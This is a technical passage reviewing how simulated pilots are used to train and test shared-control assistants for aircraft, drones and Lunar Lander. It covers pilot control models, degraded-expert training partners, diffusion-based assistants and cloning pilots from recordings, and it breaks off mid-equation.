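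The table also includes two figures calculated from the same equation. The first is how much larger the vehicle's movement is than the target's at the crossover frequency. The second is the error, as a share of the target's movement, when the target moves slowly, at 0.5 rad/s.

| Case | $\omega_c$ | $\tau$ | Phase margin | Exaggeration at $\omega_c$ | Error on the slow target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
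| No assistant | 4.0 | 0.25 s | 33° | 1.8 times | 13% |
| Assistant adds 0.1 s | 4.0 | 0.35 s | 10° | 5.9 times | 13% |
| Pilot slows down | 2.9 | 0.35 s | 33° | 1.8 times | 18% |

A test with a slow target would not reveal the loss of margin, because the error stays at 13%. The test would show a change only after the pilot had slowed down to make the vehicle safe again, and that change would look like worse flying.

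The margin reaches zero when $\omega_c\tau = \pi/2$, and a pilot-induced oscillation then sustains itself. To reach that point, this pilot would have to raise $\omega_c$ from 4 to 6.3 rad/s without the assistant, but only to 4.5 rad/s with it, which a pilot in a hurry could easily do. In the flights that oscillated, the damaged NF-15B's roll response fell off sharply above 4 to 5 rad/s, and such a fall-off normally adds lag in the band where pilots operate.

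An assistant can add lag even if it has no explicit delay. A filter that smooths the pilot's commands with a time constant of 0.1 seconds adds 22 degrees of phase lag at 4 rad/s, almost as much as a pure delay of 0.1 seconds. A policy that updates ten times a second and holds its output in between adds about 0.05 seconds of delay on average. An engineer can measure the lag before anyone flies by feeding the trained policy sine waves between 1 and 5 rad/s in place of the pilot's commands. Both small and large waves need testing, because a neural network may respond to them differently.

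### How hard people push

The crossover frequencies in the first table do not suit every pilot. Jakimovska, Pool and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Hess Adaptive Pilot Model for Modeling Human Operator's Control Adaptations*, analysed recordings of ten people who had no experience of tracking tasks before the experiment. With a vehicle close to $K/s$, their crossover frequencies ranged from 0.75 to 1.58 rad/s and their phase margins from 65 to 81 degrees. The display and the target differed from those in the classic experiments, and the researchers attribute these values partly to instructions that did not push people to fly aggressively.

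They also calculated which settings would have given the smallest error. For the $K/s$ vehicle, these were a crossover at 2.8 rad/s and a margin of 44 degrees; for a vehicle close to $K/s^2$, they were 3.5 rad/s and only 5 degrees. The seven people who flew the second vehicle consistently enough to be modelled kept their crossover between 1.3 and 2.0 rad/s and their margin at 35 degrees or more. People accept more error than necessary in return for stability and less work.

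The optimal control model, which Kleinman, Baron and Levison introduced in 1970, builds this trade into the equations. It assumes that a well-trained, motivated pilot does as well as human limits allow. In a simple version, the pilot minimizes the average of

$$e^2 + \rho\, \dot u^2,$$

where $\dot u$ is the speed of the stick and $\rho$ sets how much the pilot dislikes moving it fast. The simulated pilot sees a delayed and noisy picture of the vehicle. From this it estimates the vehicle's state at the time of the picture, predicts forward across the delay, and calculates the command that minimizes the cost. Muscle lag and a little random error then act on the command.

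The crossover model handles one control loop at a time. The optimal control model extends the approach to several at once, according to *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy, 2020). This matters for a drone that someone has to steer, turn and hold at a height, but the model has more constants to set. Trujillo and Gregory write in *Wetware, Hardware, or Software Incapacitation* that later versions became very complex when engineers applied them to realistic simulations.

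### Pilots who retune themselves

Both models describe a pilot who has finished adjusting to the vehicle. Simulating a pilot whose aircraft has just changed requires a rule for changing the gains. The control engineer Ronald Hess proposed one for a simulated pilot with two gains, one on position error and one on the rate of movement. The model smooths the difference between the commanded and actual rates, and changes the gains when this signal exceeds three times its usual size.

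Jakimovska and colleagues tested the rule on recordings in which the vehicle's dynamics switched between roughly $K/s$ and roughly $K/s^2$ partway through. Seven people had usable data for the switch to the harder dynamics. With Hess's smoothing, the trigger fired for one of them. With less smoothing, it fired for five, but for only two when the target followed a different path. In simulations that varied the moment of the switch, it fired 53% of the time with one target path and 74% with the other. The constant that sets the size of the adjustment also had to be tuned for each person, and the tuned values spanned a thirtyfold range.

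When the vehicle became easier to fly, the trigger never fired, because the error did not grow. This matters for training an assistant, which is usually meant to make the vehicle easier to fly. The loss of accuracy was small in this experiment, where the old gains still reproduced people's stick movements almost as well as before, but it could be larger if an assistant changes the vehicle more.

Tohidi and Yildiz did without a trigger. Their simulated pilot adjusts all the time, so as to make the pair behave like the crossover model. Its command is

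$$u(t) = \theta(t)\,x(t) + \int_{-\tau}^{0} \lambda(t,\eta)\,u(t+\eta)\,d\eta + k(t)\,r(t),$$

where $x$ is the state of the vehicle and the pilot's muscles. The integral runs over the commands of the last $\tau$ seconds, which have not yet taken effect, and so lets the pilot allow for corrections already on their way. The quantities $\theta$, $\lambda$ and $k$ change in proportion to the gap between the pair's actual response and the crossover model's. NASA's adaptive controllers learn by the same kind of rule, so here the pilot is in effect a second adaptive controller. Tohidi and Yildiz prove that the gap shrinks to zero if the delay is below some limit. The proof assumes a linear vehicle, a known delay and known muscle dynamics.

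To validate the model, Tohidi and Yildiz had eleven students track a target on a laptop with a joystick. After 70 seconds the vehicle changed, for example from $4/(s+1)$ to $6/(s+0.5)$, which made it both more sensitive and slower to settle. They tested six conditions, combining three types of vehicle with either a sudden or a gradual change. The simulated pilot used a delay of 0.3 seconds, the students' average. In the condition they describe in detail, the simulated pilot's path stayed almost entirely between the highest and lowest of the students' paths.

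Their statistical test is weaker evidence because it averages the difference between the simulated and real paths over each student's run, so positive and negative differences cancel. The mean difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero in all six conditions. However, the target swings evenly about zero, so a simulated pilot that never moved the stick might also have passed. The experiment supports the model as a rough picture of a typical student, but it does not show that the model reproduces anyone's moment-to-moment corrections, which an assistant would be learning from.

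### When the controller adapts too

An adaptive controller usually comes with a proof that the vehicle will follow its reference model. *Modeling, Control and Human-In-The-Loop Stability Analysis of an Elastic Quadrotor* (2020) points out that this proof is not enough when a person is flying. The pilot's commands are the input to the reference model, so if the pilot's corrections grow without limit, the vehicle can follow the reference model into an ever larger oscillation. The paper therefore checks the stability of the reference model and a linear pilot model with a delay, connected in a loop. In the simplest case, where the two together have the crossover form, the stability condition is again $\omega_c\tau < \pi/2$.

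That pilot does not adapt. Habboush and Yildiz (2022), in *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay*, let both sides adapt at once. The controller corrects for a damaged aircraft while the pilot adjusts to an aircraft that the controller keeps changing. If all the pilot's learning rates equal $\gamma$, their proof of stability needs

$$\tau\left[(\mu + 2\gamma^2)\,\alpha_3 + (1 + 2\gamma^2)(\alpha_1 + \tau\alpha_2)\right] < q.$$

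The three $\alpha$'s are upper limits on the squared size of the aircraft's motion and the pilot's commands, $\mu$ depends on the limits on the controller's gains, and $q$ comes from the design. The permitted delay is shorter for a pilot who adjusts quickly. At high learning rates, doubling $\gamma$ cuts it to about a quarter. Slower adjustment allows more delay but loosens the guaranteed limit on tracking error. Beyond the permitted delay the proof no longer applies, though the pair may still be stable.

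An engineer can't use the inequality to choose a safe learning rate for the controller, because $\gamma$ is a parameter of the pilot. Habboush and Yildiz tested the controller's learning rate by simulating the pitch motion of a Boeing 747. They made the aircraft unstable and cut the elevator's effectiveness to 60% after 35 seconds. With the controller's learning rate at 1, the simulated pilot tracked well. At 0.01, the commands of both pilot and controller oscillated rapidly between their limits. The slow controller probably left the pilot to stabilize the aircraft despite a delay of 0.3 seconds.

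The result agrees with the NASA simulator experiments in which people did better with fast adaptation. However, it is based on only two settings that differ by a factor of 100, one aircraft and no real pilot. In NASA's F/A-18 flights, fast learning helped set off an oscillation. These analyses establish that a learning rate is safe only for a certain range of pilot delays and gains. A claim that a controller is stable should state that range.

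### Dividing the work between pilot and autopilot

Eraslan and colleagues use a pilot model to decide what the pilot and the autopilot should each do after a failure. They work with "capacity for maneuver", the range a control surface still has before it reaches its limit. An autopilot that is losing control of a damaged aircraft tends to use up this range.

In one arrangement, the autopilot flies until the pilot takes over, and the pilot model determines when that should happen. The model tracks how fast the remaining capacity is changing and signals a takeover when the smoothed rate is more than three standard deviations from its average in normal flight. Fifteen people, one of them a trained pilot, tried this on a desktop simulator with a severe failure that slowed the aircraft's response and added a delay of 0.2 seconds. They heard a sound when it was time to take over. The jump in error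 below compares the ten seconds after the failure with the ten seconds before.

| Takeover signal | Seconds after the failure | Tracking error | Jump in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, autopilot throughout | – | 478 | – |
| Immediate | 0 | 354 | 82 |
| Timed by the pilot model | 1.1 | 348 | 26 |
| Late | 5.5 | 383 | 216 |

The model's timing gave a smoother handover than an immediate signal, with no real difference in tracking error over the whole run. With a milder failure and only three participants, the handovers were about equally rough whatever the timing. The autopilot was simple, with fixed gains, so it was not hard to outperform. Because the sound told people when to act, the experiment tests whether 1.1 seconds is a good moment for a takeover, but it can't confirm the model's premise that pilots sense the loss of capacity for themselves.

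In the other arrangement, an adaptive autopilot flies throughout and the pilot supervises. The pilot uses a lever to set a number from 1 to 20, which determines how much margin the autopilot keeps from the limits of the control surfaces. With a larger margin, the aircraft follows the commanded path less closely. Ten of the same people supervised the autopilot this way in a simulation of an F-16 whose controls dropped to 20% and then 15% of normal effectiveness. The aircraft tracked its altitude and speed better than it did under any of three autopilots working alone.

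The participants' contribution to these results is unclear. Colours and sounds indicated when a failure had happened and how bad it was, and in training the experimenter had given participants the best setting for each single failure. The best results also relied on a damage estimate that the software entered automatically. One of the rival autopilots fixed the same holding-back number at 50, well outside the range available to the participants.

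### Inferring what the pilot is trying to do

The optimal control model starts from a cost and derives the pilot's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning goes the other way, from recorded behaviour to a cost that would explain it. Town, Morrison and Kamalapurkar (2023), in *Pilot Performance modeling via observer-based inverse reinforcement learning*, want to use such costs to recommend flight paths that suit a drone pilot's preferences and skill. They assume that the pilot minimizes

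$$J = \int_0^\infty \left(X^\top Q X + U^\top R U\right) dt,$$

where $X$ is the drone's state, $U$ is the pilot's commands, and the matrices $Q$ and $R$ hold the weights to be inferred. A pilot who minimizes this cost follows a fixed linear rule, $U = -KX$.

They tested the method in 13 flights of a real quadcopter, but the pilot was a computer program that followed exactly such a rule. The method recovered $K$ almost perfectly each time, but the cost function weights it found were far from the true ones and differed from flight to flight, depending on the random starting guess.

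Near hover, a drone's forward and sideways motions hardly affect each other. Multiplying every weight for forward motion by ten leaves the best way to fly the same, so no amount of recorded flight can show how much the pilot cares about one direction compared with the other. This does no harm while the drone behaves normally. But a failure can tie the two directions together, as the NF-15B's frozen tail surface tied pitch to roll. The pilot then has to trade one against the other, and a cost function with the wrong balance between them would predict the wrong trade.

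The test was also easier than one with a person would be. The program had no reaction time and saw the drone's full state. Town and colleagues gave the method the positions of the zero weights, and they added a mixture of sine waves to the commands to make the data varied enough. They say that experiments with human pilots must come next, and that the added signals might annoy a person flying.

### Using the equations to train an assistant

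Published work that puts a crossover or optimal control pilot inside reinforcement learning still seems to be rare. *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the more usual approach. Its policies are rewarded for reproducing the roll, yaw, flight-path angle and speed in a real pilot's flight records, or in a mathematical description of the manoeuvre. The trained policy flies like the recording, but the training includes no pilot with whom an assistant could share the controls.

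The equations can be used in training. In a simulator running at 50 steps a second, the simulated pilot can read an error several steps old from a buffer, multiply it by a gain, and add a term for the error's rate of change if the vehicle needs lead. The command then passes through a filter that models the muscles. Eraslan and colleagues use $100/(s^2 + 14.14s + 100)$, as do Jakimovska and colleagues. This filter delays slow movements by about 0.14 seconds, so for a total delay of 0.25 seconds, the buffer should add only about 0.11 seconds.

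The simulated pilot also needs random variation. Modellers have long added a noise signal, called the remnant, to represent the stick movements that a linear equation does not explain. Without noise in training, an assistant could calculate the exact error, and so the target, from each command, and would then fail with a person whose commands are less exact. Drawing a new gain and delay for each flight guards against a similar dependence on one set of habits, and the measurements above suggest how wide the range should be.

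Training keeps changing how the vehicle responds, so if the assistant starts to add lag, a simulated pilot with a fixed gain will oscillate where a person would slow down. One remedy is to pause training periodically, measure the combined response of the vehicle and assistant, and reset the pilot's gain to restore a chosen phase margin.

Control equations suit continuous tracking, such as holding a heading, a hover or a place in formation. They are the natural choice for proving stability, because the proofs need the pilot written as an equation. They also need little data, because a few minutes of flying can be enough to estimate a gain and a delay. Training a neural network to copy a person takes far more.

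Control equations are a poor choice when the hard part is working out what the pilot wants. Every model here receives the target $r$ from outside, so none of them can simulate a pilot choosing between the red chair and the door, or changing their mind halfway. To model people who choose their moves by guessing what others will do, researchers use different tools, such as level-k models of bounded reasoning. Control equations also handle surprise poorly, as the unreliable trigger in Hess's model showed.

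Pilots may also differ in strategy, which no choice of gain can capture. Trujillo and Gregory built a simple predictor of stick movements and tuned it separately to each run. Its one setting differed between pilots, rose during control-surface failures and fell afterwards. The 17 people in their larger experiment formed roughly three groups. Trujillo and Gregory suggest that some pilots correct the error continuously, while others let it build up and then remove it with one quick movement. A linear equation can imitate continuous correction, but to imitate the second strategy it would need a threshold below which the simulated pilot does nothing. An assistant trained with a simulated pilot that lacks this threshold could wrongly treat a waiting pilot as satisfied.

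## Training with a degraded expert, or with no pilot

To create a degraded expert, the designer trains a policy that receives the goal and the vehicle's state, then adds delays or random errors. The designer trains the assistant alongside this policy without giving the assistant the goal. This method requires a simulator and a reward, but no control equations or recordings of people.

### Spoiling an expert

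Reddy and colleagues developed the method in the game Lunar Lander, which places the landing site at random in each episode and marks it with two flags. A person can see the flags, but the assistant receives only the lander's motion, position and leg contacts. To make an expert, they added the site's coordinates to these inputs and trained a policy that landed successfully in 72% of episodes. They then made two poor pilots from this policy.

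The laggy pilot repeats its previous action with probability 0.85 at each step, so it holds an action for 1/(1 − 0.85), or about 6.7 steps, on average. At 50 frames a second that is 0.13 seconds, though about one action in twenty lasts longer than 0.36 seconds. Unlike a person, who reacts to what the vehicle was doing a moment ago, the laggy pilot bases each new choice on the current state. The noisy pilot takes a random action 30% of the time. These random actions usually last a single frame, which is much shorter than a person's mistaken key press.

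They also used the nudging pilot described earlier, which is not a degraded expert. It only fires a side thruster to signal a direction and leaves the rest of the flying to the assistant.

The assistant learns its action values by Q-learning. Training moves the value of each action $a$, given the state $s$ and the pilot's command $a_h$, toward a target:

$$Q(s, a_h, a) \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a_h', a').$$

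Here $r$ is the reward for the step. The target includes the pilot's next command, $a_h'$, so the learned values depend on the training partner's habits. In this game, the general part of the reward penalized speed and tilt. The feedback part gave a large bonus for landing at the intended site and a large penalty for crashing or leaving the area. When a person is flying, the network updates only between episodes, since updating at every step can make the game stutter.

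### One poor command at three settings

Lunar Lander has six actions, each combining a steering command (left, right or off) with a main engine setting (on or off). In this invented example, the lander is falling fast and the pilot presses left with the engine off. The assistant applies the same selection rule as on the quadrotor, and measures an action's closeness to the pilot's command by counting how many of the two parts match.

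| Action | Value | Score above the worst | Parts that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off, engine on | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| Left, engine on | 40 | 80 | 1 |
| Right, engine on | 35 | 75 | 0 |
| Off, engine off | −5 | 35 | 1 |
| **Left, engine off (pilot)** | −10 | 30 | 2 |
| Right, engine off | −40 | 0 | 1 |

At α = 0 the lander fires its engine without steering, and at α = 1 it follows the pilot's command and keeps falling. At α = 0.6 an action needs a score of at least 40. The pilot's command scores lower, so the assistant chooses the closest action that qualifies, which is steering left with the engine on. This keeps the pilot's steering and adds thrust. At α = 0.7 the threshold drops to 30, and the pilot's command would qualify.

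The rule has two weaknesses that follow from the arithmetic. First, it measures each action against the spread between the best and worst values, however small, so it can override a pilot when the choice hardly matters. If the six values ran from 50 to 51, for example, the rule at α = 0.6 would still discard the lowest ones. Second, the values are optimistic because the maximum in the learning target assumes that the best action follows at every later step. At α = 0.6 the pilot may instead send another poor command that is just good enough to pass, so a series of commands that each look tolerable can still end in a crash.

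### What the simulated pilots showed

Each simulated pilot did better with an assistant trained alongside it, mainly because it crashed less often. In the last row, the pilot always sends "do nothing".

| Pilot | Alone: landed / crashed | With assistant: landed / crashed | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy | 15% / 75% | 29% / 19% | 0.8 |
| Noisy | 15% / 70% | 24% / 16% | 0.5 |
| Nudging | 0% / 100% | 6% / 65% | 0.2 |
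| Absent | – | 3% / 16% | 0 |

More than half of the assisted episodes with the laggy and noisy pilots ended in neither a successful landing nor a crash, presumably because the lander came down in the wrong place or ran out of time. When Reddy and colleagues varied α, the laggy and noisy pilots did best at about 0.5, but the nudging pilot did best at 0, with the assistant choosing every action.

With the laggy pilot, an assistant that explicitly inferred the landing site using Bayes' rule did better than one that received only the raw command. The inference relied on the pilot being nearly optimal, and the laggy pilot was close enough for it to work.

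The cross-play test paired each assistant with every pilot for 100 episodes. The cells give the number of successful landings.

| Trained with | Flown with absent | Nudging | Laggy | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent pilot | 2 | 2 | 29 | 4 |
| Nudging | 18 | 46 | 31 | 23 |
| Laggy | 0 | 0 | 31 | 23 |
| Noisy | 10 | 10 | 38 | 21 |

The first row weakens the case for training with a simulated pilot. An assistant trained with no pilot helped the laggy pilot about as well as one trained with that pilot, with 29 landings compared to 31. Reddy and colleagues concluded that designers could save people's time by first training the assistant without a pilot and then adjusting it to a real one.

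The same assistant, however, made the noisy pilot worse, lowering its landing rate from 15% to 4%. The paper does not explain why the noisy and laggy pilots fared differently. Perhaps the assistant had only received "do nothing" as the pilot's command, so its values for any other command were untrained guesses. A laggy pilot holds each command for several frames, while a noisy one keeps switching, which could make the guesses jump from frame to frame.

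The table also doesn't show that an assistant needs to train with the pilot it will serve. The assistant trained with the nudging pilot did as well with both degraded experts as the one trained with the laggy pilot. But it also landed 18 times with the absent pilot, whose commands contain no information about the site, so part of its advantage must come from something else. Reddy and colleagues had adjusted the reward to help the nudging pilot when they varied α. If they kept that adjustment here, it would also explain why the nudging pilot and its assistant landed 46 times in 100, compared with only 6% in the earlier table.

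### Twelve people in the game, four with a drone

In the first human study, 12 people practiced Lunar Lander for 20 episodes, then played 30 episodes alone and 30 with an assistant. Reddy and colleagues made the lander's legs tougher because the standard game was too hard for people. They set α to 0.6 while the player was pressing a key and to 0 otherwise, and added a key that players could press when they chose to do nothing.

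All 12 players landed more often and crashed less often with the assistant. Players and the assistant together landed more often than the assistant did alone, but they also crashed more often. Players found the assistant good at preventing crashes, but somewhat inconsistent, and they thought it stabilized the lander too much, which slowed the descent.

In the quadrotor study, four people each attempted 20 landings alone and 20 with the assistant. They could see only through the drone's camera and had 30 seconds per flight. They rarely reached the pad alone but reached it consistently with the assistant. They typically turned the drone toward the object, then released the keys to let the assistant land. Reddy and colleagues call this evidence mainly anecdotal because the group was so small. Because α was always 0 or 1, the study tested taking turns at the controls but did not test the rule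 that alters a poor command.

Neither study tested a degraded expert as a training partner. Both assistants trained first with no pilot and then continued learning from the person flying. The results therefore support adapting an assistant to the person flying after training it without a pilot, but they provide little evidence about whether an assistant trained with the laggy or noisy pilot would suit a person straight away.

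### The case for leaving the pilot out

Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023) argue against simulated pilots altogether in *To the Noise and Back*. An assistant trained with an inaccurate simulated pilot may not suit real people, and reinforcement learning also needs a task-specific reward, which can be hard to write. Their assistant learns only from demonstrations of good behaviour, with the goal removed from the data.

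It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise in small steps. Starting from pure noise, the trained model produces an action that an expert might take in the current state. Yoneda and colleagues start from the pilot's command instead, after adding some noise to it:

$$\tilde a = \sqrt{c}\;a_h + \sqrt{1-c}\;\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard random noise and $c$ sets how much of the command survives. At $c = 0.96$ the model receives 98% of the command plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. At $c = 0.36$ it receives 60% plus noise of 0.8. More noise makes the result more like the expert's behaviour and less like what the pilot asked for. The designer still has to choose this balance, much as Reddy and colleagues had to choose α.

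McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, found that such an assistant can make an expert pilot perform much worse. In a simulated task with a two-jointed arm, the expert hit 18.8 targets a minute alone and none when the diffusion assistant corrected every command. The targets could appear anywhere within reach, and McMahan and colleagues suggest that the assistant could not infer their exact positions from the commands.

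Their remedy, Interventional Diffusion Assistance (IDA), leaves the pilot's command alone unless the assistant's action is better for every possible goal. They first train an expert that receives the goal, and keep its estimates of the value of each action. They then train a diffusion assistant on 10 million of the expert's actions with the goal deleted. In use, IDA compares the assistant's action $a_r$ with the pilot's for each goal $g$ in the set of possible goals $\mathcal{G}$:

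$$A = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \operatorname{sign}\big[Q(s, a_r \mid g) - Q(s, a_h \mid g)\big].$$

The assistant's action replaces the pilot's only if $A = 1$. Suppose there are three landing pads, and steering left would be better than the pilot's command for two of them but worse for the third. Then $A = (1 + 1 - 1)/3 = 1/3$, and IDA keeps the pilot's command. If the pilot is about to flip the lander over, the assistant's action is better for all three pads, so $A = 1$ and IDA uses it.

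With the arm, IDA preserved the expert's 18.8 hits a minute and raised a noisy pilot's rate from 1.6 to 3.3, but it barely changed the laggy pilot's rate. In Lunar Lander, eight people without previous experience each played 90 episodes in each of three conditions.

| Condition | Landed on target | Crashed | Ran out of time | Landed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
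| Diffusion assistant always active | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| IDA | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The lander crashed more than twice as often with IDA as with the always-active assistant, but IDA almost eliminated failures where the lander hovered until time ran out or settled in the wrong place. Participants also rated IDA higher for ease and control. It intervened most at the start of an episode, when the game gives the lander a random push, and at touchdown.

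This is strong evidence that an assistant can help people without training beside a simulated pilot. IDA still depends on simulation and reward, because its value estimates came from an expert trained with both. It is also still subject to distribution shift, because a struggling novice reaches states that an expert rarely visits. The estimates were poor in unfamiliar states until McMahan and colleagues started the expert's training episodes from random positions.

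McMahan and colleagues argue that with IDA, the pilot and assistant together do at least as well as the pilot when the pilot is good, and at least as well as the assistant when the pilot is poor. The guarantee for poor pilots is doubtful, because its proof assumes that whenever IDA does not intervene, the pilot's action is at least as good as the assistant's for all goals. This is false in the example with $A = 1/3$, where IDA leaves the command alone although the assistant's action is better for two of the three pads. The pilot may be heading for one of those two. A pilot who flies competently toward the wrong pad also gets no help, because the command is not bad for every goal.

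### Faster assistants and longer plans

Later work has kept the demonstrations and changed how the assistant uses them. *FlashBack* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compressed the repeated noise removal into a single step. In Lunar Lander with a laggy pilot, this cut the computing time per action from 13.6 to 0.9 milliseconds, which matters because delay in the loop reduces the pilot's phase margin.

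They trained without a pilot but tested with four kinds of degraded expert, including a slow pilot that gave the expert's commands scaled down by 47%. This pilot landed 75% of the time alone, 93% with the older diffusion assistant and only 80% with the new one. The new method treats a command as a good action plus random noise, and a command that is always too weak doesn't fit that description. That can't be the whole explanation, because in a task of inserting a peg with a simulated arm, the new assistant raised the slow pilot's success from 30% to 60% and the older one did not help.

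Degraded experts with the same label can differ greatly. Reddy, McMahan and Sun and their colleagues all used a value of 0.85 for the laggy pilot in Lunar Lander, but when flying alone it succeeded 15%, 61% and 40% of the time, respectively. The game versions and experts differed, and McMahan and colleagues made the errors come in bursts. For another pilot, Sun and colleagues increased the added noise until success fell to about 20%. This makes the task hard enough to be a useful test, but it doesn't make the pilot's errors resemble a person's.

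Their human test is more informative about the effort required. Two operators recorded 180 demonstrations on a real robot arm in an hour, with no simulator or reward. Ten other people then inserted pegs while watching through a side camera that gave them little sense of depth. They succeeded in 40 of 60 attempts alone and 50 of 60 with the assistant. Sun and colleagues caution that very clean demonstrations may teach an assistant to reject safe but unusual movements.

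Other successors use some information about the person again. *Diffusion-SAFE* (2025) trains a driving assistant on expert laps alone, but trains a second model on other recorded driving to predict what the driver intends. In *DiSCo* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the assistant plans a whole sequence of actions that must be consistent with the pilot's recent ones. Those recent actions help narrow down the pilot's goal, since a single command can fit several goals.

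In the published driving results, the assistant that planned further ahead reached the goal more often but also crashed more often. According to Wizwand's *Goal Navigation on MetaDrive 4-Goal*, a page that collects benchmark scores, DiSCo reached the goal in 47.1% of runs and crashed in 50%. An assistant that used only the current state reached it in 20% and crashed in 12%. With no assistant, nearly every run ended in a crash. For a real vehicle, DiSCo's fourfold increase in crashes over the current-state assistant would probably outweigh its higher success rate.

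*SAPS* (2026) goes further in reusing existing policies by blending a person's commands with a large pretrained robot model. But the argument is not settled. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* treats the choice of simulated pilot as a central difficulty and builds its pilot from human data.

### A scripted pilot and 29 people

The best evidence that a simple simulated pilot can prepare an assistant for real people comes from a drone study. Backman, Kulić and Chung (2023), in *From Novice to Skilled*, trained an assistant entirely in simulation, then tested it with 29 people without training it further. Participants stood 11 metres from a circle of nine platforms. They had to photograph some platforms from above and land on others, with the drone turned to within 20 degrees of the platform's direction. The assistant did not receive the target,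 and the drone followed the average of the assistant's command and the pilot's.

The simulated users were scripts with four adjustable settings. Two described how fast and how far the thumbs moved on the joysticks. The other two affected where the pilot believed the platform to be. In simplified notation, the estimate $\hat G$ of the true target $G$ changed at each step by

$$\hat G_{i+1} = \hat G_i + k_c\,(a_r - a_h) + k_d\,(G - \hat G_i).$$

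The last term corrects the estimate at a rate set by the pilot's depth perception, $k_d$. The middle term makes the pilot follow the assistant, and $k_c$ sets how closely. If the pilot aims to the left of a platform and the assistant steers right, the pilot's estimate also moves right. These simulated pilots therefore misjudged the target, as people do at a distance, and responded to the assistant, whereas a standard degraded expert does neither. Backman and colleagues drew new values for all four settings after each round of training.

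| Task | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Landings | 10 of 60 | 167 of 174 |
| Photographs | 38 of 70 | 196 of 203 |

The unassisted figures come from only ten of the participants, who returned the following week. Their extra practice should have improved their unassisted flights, so the order of testing is unlikely to explain the gain from assistance. Ten volunteers may not represent the whole group, but the difference in landings, 17% unassisted against 96% assisted, is too large for that to matter much.

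The assistant could also turn on red and green lights. In training, some simulated users would not finish a task until they had seen a green light, so the assistant had an incentive to signal at the right moment. Nobody told the participants what the colours meant, but the lights cut the time taken to get a photograph by 19%, and people preferred flying with them.

Many participants lost track of which way the drone was facing and flew it in the wrong direction, a mistake that none of the simulated users' four settings represents. The automatic safety system had to intervene 119 times during the assisted flights. On the way to a platform, before the pilot's target was clear, assistance made no significant difference to the time taken, and the assisted drones flew further. Almost all the benefit came near the platform, where the target was easier to infer and precision mattered most.

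The learning algorithm mattered as well as the simulated pilot, so a poor result may come from either. With the same simulated users, a standard algorithm produced an assistant that succeeded in 76% of simulated landings and 46% of photographs. The improved version reached 98% and 95%, largely because it was better at remembering earlier events, such as whether the pilot had already asked for a picture.

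One of the researchers flew 20 missions with the assistant and 20 without it outdoors, where the drone's position estimates were worse. The drone landed successfully in 80% of missions with the assistant and 45% without it. It drifted and responded late to commands, so the vehicle's behaviour changed more than the pilot's.

### When a simple pilot is enough

A scripted pilot or degraded expert is a reasonable choice when the assistant's main job is the same for everyone, such as keeping a lander upright or centring a drone over a platform that the person has nearly reached. It also helps if the person keeps the important decisions. Participants in the drone study liked automatic alignment, but participants in earlier studies by Backman and colleagues disliked an assistant that forced a landing. If good demonstrations are easy to record and the assistant only has to prevent errors that are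 bad for every goal, the designer may not need a simulated pilot for training, though one is still useful for testing.

Several cheap checks can show trouble before anyone flies:

- Pair the assistant with the unspoiled expert. If the expert does worse than it does alone, the assistant is overriding good commands.
- Replace the pilot's commands with a recording from a flight to another goal. If the vehicle still ends up in the same place, the assistant has learned to ignore the pilot.
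- Train a second assistant beside a different degraded expert. If the two behave very differently with the same test pilot, the result depends on details of the simulation that no one has matched to people.
- Vary the assistance setting for each type of pilot. If the best values are far apart, one fixed setting will not suit a mixed group.

With real people, a fall in crashes can hide a rise in timeouts, landings in the wrong place or interventions by a safety system. The clearest sign that the simulated pilot doesn't match real people is a mistake that they make repeatedly and it never makes. If the mistake depends on the situation, as losing track of the drone's heading does, adding more random errors won't reproduce it. The designer then has to script the mistake or train the simulated pilot on recordings of people flying.

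## Training with a pilot copied from recordings

A recording of novices flying a drone will contain moments when they lose track of which way it faces, so nobody has to script that mistake. Behavioural cloning turns such a recording into a simulated pilot. From pairs of a situation $s_i$ and the command $a_i$ that the person gave in it, training looks for the policy that makes the recorded commands most likely:

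$$\hat\pi_h = \arg\max_\pi \sum_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i).$$

Copying a pilot from recordings is ordinary supervised learning and needs no reward. The clone then takes the pilot's place in a simulator, where the assistant trains with it. But the recordings usually show people flying alone, while the clone has to fly with an assistant.

### One clone for each novice

Schaff and Walter gave the first full account of an assistant trained this way. Nine novices played a version of Lunar Lander with continuous thrust, and 14 flew a simulated drone toward a floating target. Schaff and Walter recorded 100 Lunar Lander episodes and 30 drone flights, presumably per person, since 30 flights among 14 people would be about two each. They then trained a separate small network to imitate each person.

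Separate clones preserve the differences between people. Suppose half the players brake early and gently while the rest brake late and hard. A single network fitted to everyone might learn the average of the two, which matches no player's flying and may not stop the lander in time.

As described earlier, the assistant adds small corrections to the pilot's command and has to keep the general reward above a floor. In the game this reward penalizes crashing, leaving the area and, slightly, burning fuel. An extra term favours slow, upright flight. With $J$ for the expected total of this reward and $d$ for the floor, the training problem is

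$$\min_{\pi_r}\;\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert a_r\rVert\big] + \lambda\,(d - J).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much weight the assistant's training gives to meeting the reward floor. Suppose the floor is 100 and the pair earns 60. The bracket equals 40, so raising $\lambda$ raises the whole expression, and the maximization increases $\lambda$. Reward then counts for more in training, and the assistant makes larger corrections. If the pair later earns 120, the bracket is negative and $\lambda$ falls, so the assistant can shrink its corrections until the total drops back toward 100. At the solution, the assistant corrects no more than the floor requires.

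In practice the network minimizes a weighted mixture,

$$L = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert a_r\rVert\big] + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,L_{\text{PPO}},$$

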